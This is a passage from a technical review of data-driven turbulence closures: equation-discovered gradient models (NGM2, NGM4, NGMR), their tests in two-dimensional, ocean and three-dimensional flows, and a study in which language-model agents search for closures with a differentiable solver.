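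Subtracting NGM2 from the stress works because the next term then explains a much larger share of the variance being fitted. Suppose NGM2 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, and the next term accounts for nine tenths of that. In a search on the whole stress, adding the term improves the fit by only 1.8 percentage points, so a method that favours short formulas may drop it. In a search on the remainder, the same term explains 90% of the variance.

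This contradicts the Chicago abstract's claim about when the additional terms emerge, although energy transfer still guided the Georgia Tech search. The researchers knew that NGM2's energy transfer was zero and ran the second regression to find a correction that would make it nonzero. Hassanzadeh's remark in the University of Chicago announcement that "just throwing data at an algorithm may not be enough" also applies to their search.

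The groups' agreement is good evidence that both searches worked but weak evidence about turbulence. Both used a Gaussian filter with variance $\Delta^2/12$, and the Taylor series determines the formula in advance for that filter.

A third search, on the stress that NGM4 leaves out, found no consistent formula in terms of the filtered velocity and pressure. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in moving to the coarse grid.

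### An equation for the missing stress

The Georgia Tech group decided to treat the missing stress as a new unknown with its own equation. NGM4 already contains the leading parts of the Leonard and cross stresses, so they added the Reynolds stress $R_{ij}$, which comes from the small eddies alone. A further SPIDER search, on the velocity, the pressure and $R_{ij}$, gave

$$\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial t} + \bar u_k\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = R_{ik}\frac{\partial\bar u_j}{\partial x_k} + R_{jk}\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial x_k} + \nu\nabla^2R_{ij} - \alpha I R_{ij}.$$

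The left side is the rate of change of the stress for an observer drifting with the fluid. The first two terms on the right stretch and turn the stress much as the flow would a streak of dye. The viscous term spreads the stress out, and the last term makes it fade.

The fitted coefficients of the drift and stretching terms were close to 1, so the researchers set them to 1. Based on the units, they expected the fading rate to scale as $\nu/\Delta^2$, but the fitted values were close to the typical vorticity of the flow. They therefore set the rate to $\alpha I$, where $I = \sqrt{2S_{ij}S_{ij}+\omega^2}$ measures the size of the local velocity gradients. The best value of $\alpha$ varied between 0.1 and 0.25 across datasets. In the earlier letter, Choi and colleagues had used $|S|/2$ for the whole rate.

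Engineers have long used similar equations for the Reynolds stress, but with the opposite sign on the stretching terms. Ugliotti and colleagues attribute the difference to two-dimensional flow. The leading formula for the small-eddy velocity, $-\tfrac{\Delta^2}{24}\nabla^2\bar u_i$, shows why. In two dimensions, the vector $\nabla^2\bar u_i$ points along the lines of constant vorticity, and its length equals the size of the vorticity gradient. When the flow draws a vortex out into a filament, those lines lengthen and crowd together, so the vector grows. The filament loses energy to the large-scale flow, but it also becomes thinner, so the filter assigns more of it to the small eddies.

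The growth does not last. When a flow with no viscosity stretches thin layers at a rate $s$, their average Reynolds stress grows at a rate of $3.6s$ if their wavelength is four filter widths and $2.5s$ if it is two. The stress shrinks at $0.2s$ at one filter width and at $2s$ at half a filter width. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the equation above gives growth of $1.5s$ at every wavelength. The fading term is therefore a compromise between growth and decay, and Ugliotti and colleagues identify it as the main limit on the model's accuracy.

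### Making the model run

The equation has a flaw that would spoil any simulation. Every term contains $R_{ij}$ exactly once, so doubling the stress everywhere gives another valid solution, and the equation doesn't determine how strong the stress is. A stress that starts at zero stays at zero, and any other stress can die out or grow without limit.

To fix this, Ugliotti and colleagues split $R_{ij}$ into its trace $k = R_{xx}+R_{yy}$ and a remainder $\mathcal R_{ij}$ whose diagonal entries add up to zero. They compute $k$ from the resolved flow, using the leading term of its Taylor series:

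$$k = \frac{\Delta^6}{6912}\,\frac{\partial\nabla^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_m}\,\frac{\partial\nabla^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_m}.$$

The remainder then obeys

$$\frac{D\mathcal R_{ij}}{Dt} = \mathcal R_{il}\frac{\partial\bar u_j}{\partial x_l} + \mathcal R_{jl}\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial x_l} - \mathcal R_{lm}S_{lm}\,\delta_{ij} + kS_{ij} + \nu\nabla^2\mathcal R_{ij} - \alpha I\mathcal R_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. NGMR is NGM4 plus $\mathcal R_{ij}$. The trace only changes the pressure, so an error in $k$ affects the energy transfer only through the source term $kS_{ij}$.

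The third term on the right side of this equation keeps the diagonal sum at zero. In two dimensions, it also cancels all the stretching in the first two terms, leaving only rotation, so the extra stress moves and rotates with the fluid. The stress also gains strength from the $kS_{ij}$ term, spreads through viscosity and decays.

The source term has the form of a negative eddy viscosity, so in a steady strain or shear it returns energy to the large eddies. It acts with a delay, unlike an ordinary negative viscosity, so if the strain changes direction along a parcel's path before the old stress has faded, the extra stress can drain energy instead. NGM4 depends only on the flow at one moment, so it cannot account for such changes.

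NGMR's extra stress is a form of memory. Jakhar and colleagues had concluded that a closure for these flows does not need memory, but their library could not represent a stress that builds up over time.

A user also has to choose a starting value for $\mathcal R_{ij}$, because the exact value is unknown in a practical simulation. Ugliotti and colleagues tried the exact value from DNS, an estimate from the Taylor series, and zero. All three gave the same long-run statistics in the stirred flow they used for this test.

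The model ran stably in this form, but energy accumulated in the shortest waves. The researchers added one damping term to the momentum equation and one to the equation for the extra stress:

$$\frac{\Delta^5}{20736}\left(\mathcal R_{lm}\mathcal R_{lm}\right)^{1/4}\nabla^6\bar u_i, \qquad \frac{\Delta^6}{1728}\,I\,\nabla^6\mathcal R_{ij}.$$

The six derivatives make the damping much stronger for short waves than for long ones. A wave four times as long as the shortest one loses strength 4,096 times more slowly. Ugliotti and colleagues call the form of these terms arbitrary and expect other numerical methods to need different terms.

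NGMR's developers also describe it as having no adjustable parameters. Users do not need to retune the model for each flow, but the description is generous because the developers chose $\alpha = 1/4$, which gave the best results in simulations, and also chose the strength of the damping.

### Offline scores

Choi and colleagues judged closures with a stricter score than pattern correlation:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{\langle A_{ij}B_{ij}\rangle}{\max\left(\langle A_{ij}A_{ij}\rangle,\ \langle B_{ij}B_{ij}\rangle\right)}.$$

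Errors in overall size lower this score, so a closure that gave half the true stress everywhere would get only 50%. The filter width was 1/64 of the side of the square. The hardest case was F1, whose eddies are only about twice that size, at a Reynolds number of about a million:

| Closure | Stress | Local energy transfer | Net transfer as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Smagorinsky | 0.3% | 22% | 129% |
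| Dynamic mixed model | 71% | 27% | 131% |
| NGM2 | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| NGM4 | 95% | 72% | 46% |
| NGM4 plus the true Reynolds stress | 99% | 97% | 103% |

The bottom row tests only part of NGMR, because its Reynolds stress comes from the DNS. It shows how well NGM4 approximates the Leonard and cross stresses, and the approximation is very good. In an LES, the model also has to compute the Reynolds stress from its own equation. Choi and colleagues tested that equation separately and found that it predicted the rate of change of $R_{ij}$ accurately for narrow filters, but less accurately as the filter width approached the size of the eddies.

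As the Reynolds number rose from about 10,000 to a million, NGM4's share of the net transfer also fell, from 59% to 46% in F1 and from 82% to 56% in F3. A less viscous flow has thinner filaments, so presumably more of the transfer involves motions close to the filter width, where NGM4 is weakest. The Chicago average of about 62% falls within the range of these results.

### Simulations of decaying and stirred flows

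Ugliotti and colleagues then ran NGMR inside LES, alongside NGM4, the similarity model and clipped versions of the dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic mixed closures.

They began with decaying turbulence, averaging over 12 starting flows. At a viscosity of $10^{-5}$ they compared a DNS with 2,048 points along each side to LES with 128. At $10^{-7}$ they used 8,192 and 256. Simulations with the two dynamic closures lost energy much too quickly. NGM4 and the similarity model did better, but only NGMR consistently matched the energy transfer and the backscatter in the filtered DNS. It also reproduced the short dips in enstrophy that occur when two vortices merge. At the lower viscosity, the vortices eventually merged into a single pair and backscatter almost stopped, but with NGM4 it levelled off instead.

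The closures differed even more in their forecasts. At the higher viscosity, NGMR's vorticity map stayed almost perfectly correlated with the DNS for about 180 turnover times, the typical time an eddy takes to turn, while the other closures began to drift from the DNS immediately. At the lower viscosity, NGMR's map was still strongly correlated after about 250 turnover times, whereas the others had lost all correlation by about 80.

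These starting flows came from F2, which had also supplied training data, so the decaying turbulence resembled what NGMR had been trained on. The stirred flows were a better test of generality because the training data included neither stirring nor drag. The most demanding, F5, had 32 stirring waves across the square in each direction and a Reynolds number of 500,000. The DNS had 8,192 points along each side and the LES had 512.

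| Closure in F5 | Energy spectrum | Vorticity | Energy transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic mixed | Poor for large and small eddies | Common values good, extremes poor | Too much drain, far too little backscatter |
| Similarity model | Large eddies good, small eddies poor | Extremes better, common values poor | Too little drain, too much backscatter |
| NGM4 | Large eddies good, small eddies poor | Extremes better, common values poor | Backscatter about right, far too little drain |
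| NGMR | Good throughout | Good throughout | Closest to filtered DNS |

NGM4 matched both common and extreme vorticity values in Chicago's tests, but in Georgia Tech's it matched only the extremes reasonably well. Extra damping may explain some of the difference. NGM4 is unstable without it at high Reynolds numbers, so the Georgia Tech runs presumably included some.

In F5, Ugliotti and colleagues report that drain outweighs backscatter in the filtered DNS, which they attribute to viscosity removing most of the energy at the smallest scales. This is puzzling because, in a steady flow with a Gaussian filter, the energy and enstrophy budgets imply a small net return of energy to the large eddies. Strong drain at some points could coexist with a net return, but the paper's explanation does not resolve the discrepancy.

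To find where NGMR breaks down, they used another stirred flow, F4, with larger eddies and a Reynolds number of two million. The energy spectrum remained accurate on a grid with 256 points along each side, which is 32 times coarser than the DNS in each direction. The vorticity distribution was still good with 128 points, which is 64 times coarser.

NGMR computes two extra fields at each step and took roughly one and a half to two times as long as NGM4 on the same grid. Halving the number of points along each side cuts computing time by a factor of about eight, so NGMR is faster overall if it can run on even a slightly coarser grid. Like every other closure in the comparison, it cannot represent stirring at scales smaller than the filter width.

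### The Reynolds number at the filter scale

Ugliotti and colleagues argue that Chicago's tests were too easy. Two processes change the energy of the resolved eddies in the absence of stirring and drag: ordinary viscosity and the transfer to or from unresolved eddies. The ratio of the second to the first is the Reynolds number at the filter scale. In terms of averages, it is

$$Re_\Delta = \frac{|\langle P\rangle|}{2\nu\langle S_{ij}S_{ij}\rangle}.$$

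When this number is small, the viscous loss far exceeds the transfer and can hide a closure's faults. At $Re_\Delta = 0.1$, a closure that gives half the correct transfer has an error of 5% of the viscous loss. At $Re_\Delta = 10$, the same closure's error is five times the viscous loss. The number also falls quickly as the grid gets finer. For narrow filters, the transfer is proportional to $\Delta^4$, according to Choi and colleagues, so halving the filter width divides $Re_\Delta$ by about 16.

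In the Georgia Tech simulations, NGM4 without added damping and a neural-network closure that Kochkov and colleagues published in 2021 both became unstable when $Re_\Delta$ was well above 1. Ugliotti and colleagues say that instability did not appear in the original studies of either closure because those tests used values well below 1.

Ugliotti and colleagues also complain that closures are tested with filters that are too narrow relative to the eddies. They define the eddy size $\ell_i$ as the filter width at which the first two terms of the Taylor series are equally large on average. For a single wave this is about 0.78 of a wavelength. Once $\Delta$ exceeds $\ell_i$, the series is no longer a useful approximation. Many closures look excellent when $\Delta/\ell_i$ is small and fail as it grows, yet the point of an LES is to use as coarse a grid as possible. They therefore want tests with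 $\Delta/\ell_i$ up to about 1 and $Re_\Delta$ above 1. They say the Chicago team used a considerably lower $\Delta/\ell_i$ and overall Reynolds number, and that this largely explains why NGM4 looked almost perfect in the Chicago tests.

The criticism is consistent with Chicago's statement that NGM4 is stable only if the grid resolves more than 80% of the enstrophy. In these flows, viscosity removes energy at a rate of $2\nu$ times the enstrophy, so a grid that resolves 80% of the enstrophy also resolves 80% of the viscous energy loss. With a sharp wavenumber cutoff, a steady flow and little drag on the small eddies, the transfer to unresolved eddies must supply the other 20%, which makes $Re_\Delta$ about $0.2/0.8$, or 0.25. The number would differ for a Gaussian filter, but Chicago's condition limits NGM4 to roughly the range that Georgia Tech considers too easy.

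The two groups largely agree on where plain NGM4 works but disagree on whether that range is good enough. Jakhar and colleagues call the restriction normal for LES. Georgia Tech has the better argument, because modellers need closures most when viscosity removes little of the resolved energy. But the instability alone does not rule out NGM4, since NGMR also relies on added damping. NGMR's accuracy in the harder tests is a stronger argument for it, though so far that evidence comes only from the group that built it. The group has put its code and data on GitHub, so others can repeat the comparison.

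The Chicago researchers do not appear to have replied in print, but they have conceded part of the point. In their 2026 study of extreme events, Guan and colleagues, who include Jakhar and Hassanzadeh, write that LES with the discovered closures is "not stable for very low resolutions", including some of practical interest for the atmosphere and ocean. They attribute this to resolution rather than Reynolds number, but the two are closely linked on a fixed grid, because raising the Reynolds number creates smaller eddies and lowers the share of enstrophy that the grid resolves. They instead return to Leith's eddy viscosity and train a neural network to set its coefficient during the simulation. They report that this works on much coarser grids than NGM4 can handle.

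## From idealised flow to oceans and three dimensions

The published NGM4 simulations, from Chicago and Georgia Tech, model two-dimensional turbulence in a square whose opposite edges are joined. The University of Chicago's announcement mentioned tests on ocean currents and "other real-world situations", but these do not appear to have produced published results by early December 2026. Jakhar and colleagues suggest that NGM4 might suffice for ocean modelling, but an ocean model breaks several of its assumptions. The best evidence so far comes from related closures, especially Zanna and Bolton's formula, which is equivalent to NGM2 in an incompressible two-dimensional flow.

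### What changes in an ocean model

Mesoscale eddies, the ones that most concern ocean modellers, are about 100 km across near the equator and 10 km near the poles. Existing global ocean models have grid spacings of roughly the same size, according to *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025). A quarter-degree grid, with points about 25 km apart, therefore resolves only some of these eddies. For a simple two-layer ocean, Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2026) found in *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure* that a half-degree grid resolves less than 25% of the eddies' kinetic energy. The resolved share of their enstrophy must be even smaller, far below the 80% that NGM4 needed in the Chicago tests.

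Ocean models also stack layers of different density. A layer can become thinner or thicker, so the horizontal flow within it can spread out or converge. The proof that NGM2 transfers no energy assumes that it can't. If $\delta$ is the rate at which the horizontal flow spreads out, the same algebra gives

$$P = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\delta\left(A_{ij}A_{ij}-\det A\right).$$

The bracket is never negative, so NGM2 returns energy where a layer spreads out and drains it where the flow converges. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the parts of NGM2 that depend on $\delta$, which Zanna and Bolton's formula leaves out, made simulations less stable in a few experiments.

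Most ocean models also calculate derivatives less accurately than the Chicago solver. The solver uses Fourier transforms, which give exact derivatives for every wave on the grid but need a regular domain. Oceans have coastlines, so most models take differences between neighbouring points instead. The usual three-point formula gives 81% of the true second derivative for a wave two filter widths long, and 41% for the shortest wave on the Chicago group's grids. NGM4's added part multiplies two second derivatives, so the formula gives 66% and 16% of its true size for the same two waves. The formula also magnifies errors that alternate from one point to the next.

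Many ocean models store different quantities at different places in each grid cell. MOM6, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration largely developed, stores vorticity at the corners and the stretching rate at the centres, so the products that cancel in NGM2's energy transfer no longer cancel exactly. Perezhogin and Zhang's team wrote a version that restores the cancellation over the whole ocean when the grid and layers are uniform, but a simpler version without this property was more stable in their harder test.

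Near a coast, the filter's averaging area includes land, a case the Taylor series does not cover. The MOM6 version sets the closure's momentum flux through the coast to zero. The grid spacing also varies from place to place, which changes the closure's coefficient. As a result, the closure can exert a small spurious force even on water that rotates like a solid disc, where the force should be zero.

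### Zanna and Bolton's formula in MOM6

Khani and Dawson published another gradient closure for ocean mesoscale eddies in 2023, in *A gradient based subgrid-scale parameterization for ocean mesoscale eddies*.

Perezhogin and colleagues first tested Zanna and Bolton's formula in a two-layer ocean where wind drives two large gyres. They compared runs on a quarter-degree grid with one on a grid with points about 1.5 km apart. All the runs included an eddy viscosity that acts mainly on short waves.

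Offline, the formula moved energy from the small resolved eddies to the large ones, much as the true stress did. Online, it did the opposite, and the simulation filled with noise near the grid scale. This is possible because NGM2, although it transfers no energy to or from unresolved eddies, can still move energy between resolved eddies of different sizes as long as the gains and losses cancel.

The researchers' first remedy was to smooth the stress before using it. They replaced each value with a weighted average over a block of three by three points, and repeated this four times. For waves that vary in one direction, this keeps 86% of the stress at a wavelength of 16 grid spacings, 53% at eight, 6% at four and none at two. The formula can then no longer add energy to the shortest waves or remove energy from them. Those losses used to balance the large eddies' gains, so without them the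 closure becomes a net source of energy, and the eddy viscosity has to remove energy instead.

A further version also removes the large-scale part of the velocity gradients before computing the stress. For long waves, this is equivalent to applying $-h^2\nabla^2$ to each gradient, where $h$ is the grid spacing. The stress then becomes a product of third derivatives, with the same form as the leading part of the Reynolds stress in the Georgia Tech model. The aim was also similar, as the researchers wanted to isolate the Reynolds stress, which earlier work had identified as the main source of backscatter.

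With these changes, the Taylor series no longer sets the closure's strength. In MOM6, the coefficient is $-\gamma h^2$, and Zanna and Bolton's original fit corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.54. The tests in the two-layer ocean used a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for the unfiltered formula, 1 for the smoothed version and 2 for the version with both filters. Perezhogin and colleagues found that one value worked across a range of grids, although all the closures did poorly at the coarsest resolutions, from a third to half a degree. The smoothed version gave the best average sea level at a quarter of a degree, while the version with both filters was better at restoring kinetic energy.

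The harder test was NeverWorld2, an idealised Atlantic with 15 layers and an open channel in the south. About 40% of its area has layers only around a centimetre thick. Early runs produced impossible velocities and other errors. To stabilise them, the team multiplied the stress by

$$\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{D^2+\tilde D^2+\omega^2}}{|f|}\right)^{-1},$$

where $D$ and $\tilde D$ measure deformation, as before, and $f$ is the Coriolis parameter, the local strength of the planet's rotation. This halves the closure where the velocity gradients are as large as $f$ and turns it off at the equator, where $f$ is zero. The team also raised $\gamma$ to 2.5 for both filtered versions.

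With only an eddy viscosity, the quarter-degree model had about a quarter of the kinetic energy of a model with a 1/32-degree grid. The filtered closures roughly tripled the quarter-degree model's energy, while the unfiltered formula raised it by at most about 25%. The table gives typical errors relative to the fine-grid model and includes, for comparison, a hand-made closure that uses negative viscosity.

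| Quarter-degree model | Depth of layer boundaries, southern channel | Average sea level |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy viscosity only | 52.1 m | 10.1 cm |
| Hand-made backscatter closure | 27.8 m | 7.1 cm |
| Zanna–Bolton, smoothed | 34.5 m | 9.0 cm |
| Zanna–Bolton, both filters | 26.9 m | 8.0 cm |

After a good deal of engineering, the discovered formula did about as well as the best hand-made closure. It took only 2.5% of the total computing time without filters, 4% with smoothing and 6% with both filters. NGM4 would probably also take little computing time, but it would face the same problems with thin layers, coasts and staggered grids, and it needs higher derivatives.

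### Closer to a climate model

Shi, Perezhogin and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data-Driven Eddy Parameterization on Climate State*, put the version with both filters into a coupled ocean-atmosphere model of a planet with one strip of land from pole to pole, with a gap in the south. Over 40 years, the closure raised the ocean's kinetic energy by about 13% and its poleward heat transport at 60°S by about 20%. The current through the southern gap fell from 699 to 645 million cubic metres per second. The sea surface cooled by about 0.2 °C at middle latitudes and warmed by about 0.4 °C south of 60°S.

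These are large effects for a formula about small eddies, but the experiment does not show whether they are improvements. The planet is imaginary, so there are no observations to compare with, and a finer coupled simulation would have taken too much computing power.

Tests with realistic geography are less encouraging. In *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna used a small network that takes velocity gradients from a three-by-three block of points as input. When the input was a single point, the network's output closely resembled Zanna and Bolton's formula. In a global quarter-degree model run for the years 1948 to 2007, the full version changed the circulation in almost the same way as a hand-made negative-viscosity closure. Both reduced errors around the Gulf Stream but moved the ocean's average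 temperature, the current around Antarctica and the Atlantic overturning circulation further from observations.

The researchers point to errors elsewhere in the model that had been compensating for the missing eddies. A more accurate closure can therefore make a climate model less accurate until modellers retune the rest of it. NGM4 could do this even if it calculated the stress perfectly.

On a half-degree grid, the network brought no clear improvement. In their calibration study, Perezhogin and colleagues therefore adjusted 14 of its parameters online. For the two-layer ocean, they ran 100 simulations of 20 years each, used the results to choose better parameters, and repeated this for ten rounds. Across two idealised oceans, the tuned network reduced errors in the average and variability of the layers' positions by factors of 1.7 to 3.3, compared with using no eddy closure. It works on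 a grid where NGM4 would probably be unstable, but it needs the tuning that NGM4 was supposed to avoid.

*New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2026) reports that in a coarse ocean forecast model, a backscatter closure gave larger errors after 100 days than Smagorinsky's closure for all five variables. The backscatter may not be the cause, because the scheme's viscosity also did worse on its own.

### Gradient closures in three dimensions

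In three dimensions, NGM2 does transfer energy:

$$P = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(-S_{ij}S_{jk}S_{ki}+\frac14\,\omega_iS_{ij}\omega_j\right).$$

The vorticity $\omega_i$ is a vector pointing along the axis of spin. The second term is positive where the flow stretches a vortex along its axis. The first is positive where the flow squeezes the fluid along one axis and spreads it along the other two, which steepens the velocity gradients. Neither can happen in a flat, incompressible flow, so both terms vanish and the two-dimensional result follows. In three-dimensional turbulence with uniform statistics, the first term averages three times the second.

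NGM2 therefore fails in three dimensions for other reasons. It still has negative viscosity, and it usually drains too little energy. An error in energy transfer matters far more in three dimensions than in the Chicago flows, where NGM4's 38% shortfall probably put the energy budget off by only about 1%. In three-dimensional turbulence at a high Reynolds number, nearly all the energy has to leave through the unresolved eddies, so a closure with the same shortfall would leave more than a third of the energy supplied to build up in the resolved flow.

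The Taylor series is also less accurate in three dimensions. In Kolmogorov's spectrum, energy falls slowly towards small scales, so eddies close to the filter width contribute much of the velocity gradient. A truncated series represents those eddies worst.

### Including energy transfer in the fit

In April 2026, Friess, Prakash and Evans (2026), in *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training*, tried to correct the weak drain during the search itself. Friess and colleagues included energy transfer in the loss, as the Chicago team had proposed but not done:

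$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\left\|\hat\tau_m^{\text{true}}-\hat\tau_m^{\text{model}}\right\|^2+\beta\left(\hat P_m^{\text{true}}-\hat P_m^{\text{model}}\right)^2\right]+\text{penalty on the weights}.$$

The sum runs over $M$ data points, and the hats mark quantities scaled by the filter width and the local velocity gradients. The number $\beta$ sets how much an error in energy transfer counts. The last term pushes unneeded weights to zero.

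The library had 23 candidates, built from the strain rate, the rotation rate and the viscosity so that they rotate correctly with the flow. The candidates used only first derivatives of velocity, so this search could not have found NGM4. The method also allows for grid cells that are longer in one direction than another, which are common near walls. All the training data came from one instant of a DNS of stirred turbulence.

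With $\beta = 1$, it kept 14 terms. Half of them contain the viscosity and fade at high Reynolds numbers. Three of the others only push equally in all directions. The remaining four are familiar. If $S$ is the strain-rate matrix and $\Omega$ the rotation-rate matrix, NGM2 is

$$\tau = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left[S^2-\Omega^2-(S\Omega-\Omega S)\right],$$

so its three parts all have a weight of $1/12$, or 0.083. The search gave them weights of 0.092, 0.069 and 0.092, with the same signs. The fourth term is an eddy viscosity, roughly a third as strong as Smagorinsky's with the usual constant. At high Reynolds numbers, then, the discovered closure is essentially a mixed model, the combination that Clark and colleagues had tried in the 1970s.

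Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 increased the weight of $S^2$ by 49% and the eddy viscosity by only 14%. The $S^2$ part accounts for the first term in NGM2's energy transfer. Much of the extra drain therefore came from strengthening part of the gradient closure.

Friess and colleagues then ran LES of three standard flows with different values of $\beta$:

| Flow | Effect of a larger β |
|---|---|
| Stirred turbulence with almost no viscosity | Less energy builds up in the shortest waves, but medium-sized eddies gain too much |
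| Taylor–Green vortex, a smooth flow that breaks down into turbulence | Results get worse |
| Channel between two walls | Average velocity improves up to about β = 1, then becomes too high near the walls |

No single value was best for all three. The researchers suspect this is because the training data came from stirred turbulence in a steady state, which gives the search little information about developing or decaying flows.

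A harder test was flow over a row of hills, where the fluid separates from the surface behind each crest and reattaches downstream. In the DNS, it reattached 5.1 hill heights from the crest. On the finer LES grid, the distance was 4.6 with the sparse closure, 4.8 with a neural network trained on the same data, and 4.5 with the dynamic Smagorinsky closure. Friess and colleagues write that the sparse closure consistently beat the dynamic Smagorinsky closure, but their results include exceptions. On the coarser grid, for example, the dynamic closure came closest to the peak wall friction.

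The sparse closure trained in 38 seconds, compared with nearly eight minutes for the network, which was already small, with 308 parameters. Each evaluation took 437 arithmetic operations instead of the network's 1,052.

The study did not compare the formula with a dynamic mixed model, which would have been the most informative baseline because the formula is close to a mixed model. The tests also do not show that the energy term keeps simulations stable. Runs with $\beta = 0$ also finished, but they still had damping from the formula's eddy viscosity and some from the solver.

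## AI agents and other searches for turbulence models in 2026

In the searches described so far, people decided which terms a formula could contain and an algorithm chose among them. *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system from Cornell University in which a large language model proposes closures itself, writes the code for them, and selects what to try next. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Unlike the relevance vector machine, it had learned a good deal about turbulence from its training text.

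### How the agents search

A run starts with a working simulation, a reference result and a written question that specifies what the agents may change. Using the results so far, the language model proposes a closure and writes it into the simulation code. The system checks the code with a short trial run and sends failures back for repair. It then runs the full simulation and records the score, or a diagnosis if the run crashed, for use in the next proposal. A closure that beats the best score so far becomes part of the starting simulation for later experiments. After 30 experiments, the system writes a report and outputs the best closure.

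The flow solver is differentiable, which means it can calculate how a small change in any coefficient would change the score. Suppose one time step turns the flow $\mathbf u_n$ into $\mathbf u_{n+1} = \Phi(\mathbf u_n, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the closure's coefficients. Then

$$\frac{d\mathbf u_{n+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\mathbf u}\,\frac{d\mathbf u_n}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\theta}.$$

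The last term is the coefficient's direct effect on this step, and the term before it carries forward the coefficient's effect on earlier steps. These derivatives let the system train a network with thousands of weights on the outcome of a simulation, whereas most earlier work trained on the stress. In a chaotic flow, the carried-forward effects can grow exponentially, so the researchers calculate them over only a limited number of steps after the flow has settled.

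Liu and colleagues showed the value of this in a test with a known answer. Their reference flow had two kinds of damping: ordinary drag, and a hyperviscosity that acts mainly on short waves. The agents had the form of both terms but not their coefficients, and the starting value for the hyperviscosity was a thousand times too small. With only scores to go on, the agents kept retuning the drag, because small changes in hyperviscosity hardly affected the scores. When the system could train the coefficients through the solver, it recovered both.

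Few modelling groups have a differentiable solver, but agents may also help build one. In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint in which agents translated a full ocean model into JAX, a programming framework that computes derivatives automatically.

### Three closures for a coarse grid

The test closest to the Chicago work is a stirred two-dimensional flow in a square with joined edges. The reference simulation had 512 points along each side and the coarse one had 64. Without a closure, the coarse simulation had about ten times too much energy in its shortest waves. The agents had to match the energy spectrum $E(k)$ of the reference by minimising

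$$\mathcal J = 100\sum_{k=1}^{30} w(k)\left[\log_{10}E(k)-\log_{10}E_{\text{ref}}(k)\right]^2,$$

where the weights $w(k)$ are proportional to $1/k$ and add up to one. A score of 9.5, which the simulation had without a closure, means that the energy at a given wavenumber is typically wrong by a factor of two. A score of 0.66 means an error of about 20%.

The researchers ran the search three times, allowing only formulas, only neural networks, or both. Each run took between 4 and 11 hours. The table shows the best closure from each run.

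| Closure | Score | Average eddy viscosity, relative to the fluid's own | Distribution of vorticity gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0 | Extreme values about ten times too common |
| Smagorinsky | 0.66 | 1.4 | Close to the reference |
| Modified Leith | 0.71 | 1.2 | Closest to the reference |
| Convolutional network | 1.96 | 2.8 | Close to the reference |

The run limited to formulas ended with Smagorinsky's 1963 closure. Its trained constant was 0.154, compared with the usual 0.17 and the 0.11 to 0.13 that Guan and Hassanzadeh had estimated for a similar flow.

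The unrestricted run modified Leith's closure by removing the large-scale part of the eddy viscosity (wavenumbers below about 12) and adding a constant equal to the fluid's own viscosity. The constant makes up more than 80% of the average eddy viscosity, so the closure does little more than double the fluid's viscosity.

The network has about 15,000 weights and calculates the eddy viscosity from the strain rate, the speed, the square of the speed and the second derivatives of the velocity. It removed too much energy from the simulated flow. The speed is also an odd choice of input, because it depends on how fast the observer is moving, while the true subgrid stress does not.

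Liu and colleagues then tested the closures, without retraining them, on other grids and with weaker and stronger stirring. All three performed well when the stirring changed. On grids with 32 and 128 points along each side, Smagorinsky's closure did best because its formula contains the grid spacing. The modified Leith closure has a cutoff and a constant that suit only the original grid.

### What the spectrum missed

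The scores of the Smagorinsky and modified Leith closures differ by 0.05, less than the variation between repeated runs of the same closure. The spectrum therefore gave the agents no basis for choosing between them, even though the modified Leith closure gave a better distribution of vorticity gradients.

One reason is that the five longest waves account for 57% of the score and the five shortest for 4.5%, while vorticity gradients depend mostly on short waves. A wave's contribution to the average squared gradient is $k^4$ times its energy, so a wave with $k=30$ contributes 1,296 times as much as one with $k=5$ and the same energy. The spectrum also doesn't show how the waves are arranged. The same energy at each wavenumber can form a few sharp filaments or many faint ones, and these have different extremes.

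Searches that scored formulas on stress error alone had also ended with NGM2, for a similar reason. NGM4 scored slightly better in those searches, but not by enough to justify a longer formula, whereas in the Cornell test the difference between the two closures was too small to distinguish from noise.

Scoring closures inside a simulation has a clear advantage over scoring them on stress, because a closure that makes the run blow up fails at once. NGM2 would probably have failed this way, but the agents could not try it or NGM4 as the subgrid stress because the solver accepted only an eddy viscosity. In two dimensions, an eddy viscosity cannot produce a stress at 45 degrees to the stretching. The agents had less freedom in this respect than the Chicago algorithm, whose library contained both formulas.

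A better score can also go with a worse description of the physics. In another run of the damping problem, the agents had to find the form of the law as well as its coefficients. They found the right combination of drag and hyperviscosity, with coefficients about 10% too low and a score of 0.76. The last experiment added Smagorinsky's closure, which was not part of the reference simulation. The score improved to 0.34, but the hyperviscosity moved further from its true value.

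In a three-dimensional channel, the agents searched for a formula for friction at the wall. Their best closure cut the error score from 55.9 to 16.5 and brought the friction closer to the DNS value, which the researchers had given the agents. But the standard wall model matched the DNS better in the logarithmic region, where the average speed grows with the logarithm of the distance from the wall.

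The Cornell agents' score stayed fixed throughout each run, whereas the Chicago team decided to change its selection score. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several statistics, flows and grid sizes in future searches, and eventually letting the agents pose new research questions from their own results. They also found that the agents mostly started from textbook closures and standard networks, and that recent specialised closures were missing. A stronger language model with access to the literature might do better.

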